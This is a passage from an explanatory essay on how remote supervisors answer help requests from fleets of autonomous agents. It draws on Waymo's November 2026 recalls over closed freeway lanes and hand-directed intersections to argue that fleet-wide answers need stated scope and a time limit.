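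The same thing could happen to software agents. If a bank changed the format of its payment confirmations overnight, thousands of language-model agents might flag the new format within the same hour. Their supervisors would need to make one decision about the format, which software could apply to all the waiting tasks, instead of answering each agent separately.

If the supervisor answers once for the whole fleet, a wrong answer will reach every agent. For example, telling cars to treat all dark traffic signals as four-way stops could be dangerous at a junction where police officers are directing traffic. The message should therefore state when it applies and let each agent report exceptions.

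### The Waymo recalls of November 2026

Eleven months after the blackout, Waymo's cars had a different problem on freeways. They entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but that a few days later three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

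California's regulator barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. Waymo also filed a recall that appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

Press accounts of the recall do not mention whether any of the cars requested help, so it is unclear whether a detector failed to raise an alert or a supervisor failed to respond. The incidents do show why a single fallback action cannot suit every situation. Cars caused harm by standing still in the blackout, but in a closed freeway lane, cars that kept moving endangered construction workers. Stopping abruptly before the cones might have endangered the traffic behind. Keeping the fleet off freeways narrows the operational design domain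 and avoids the choice between stopping and continuing there, even if no car can recognise a closed lane.

A second recall on the same day concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November. A remote supervisor's answer can go out of date in the same way. If the supervisor approves a turn and the car starts it 20 seconds later, a pedestrian may have stepped into the road, so the agent also needs to know how long the answer remains valid.
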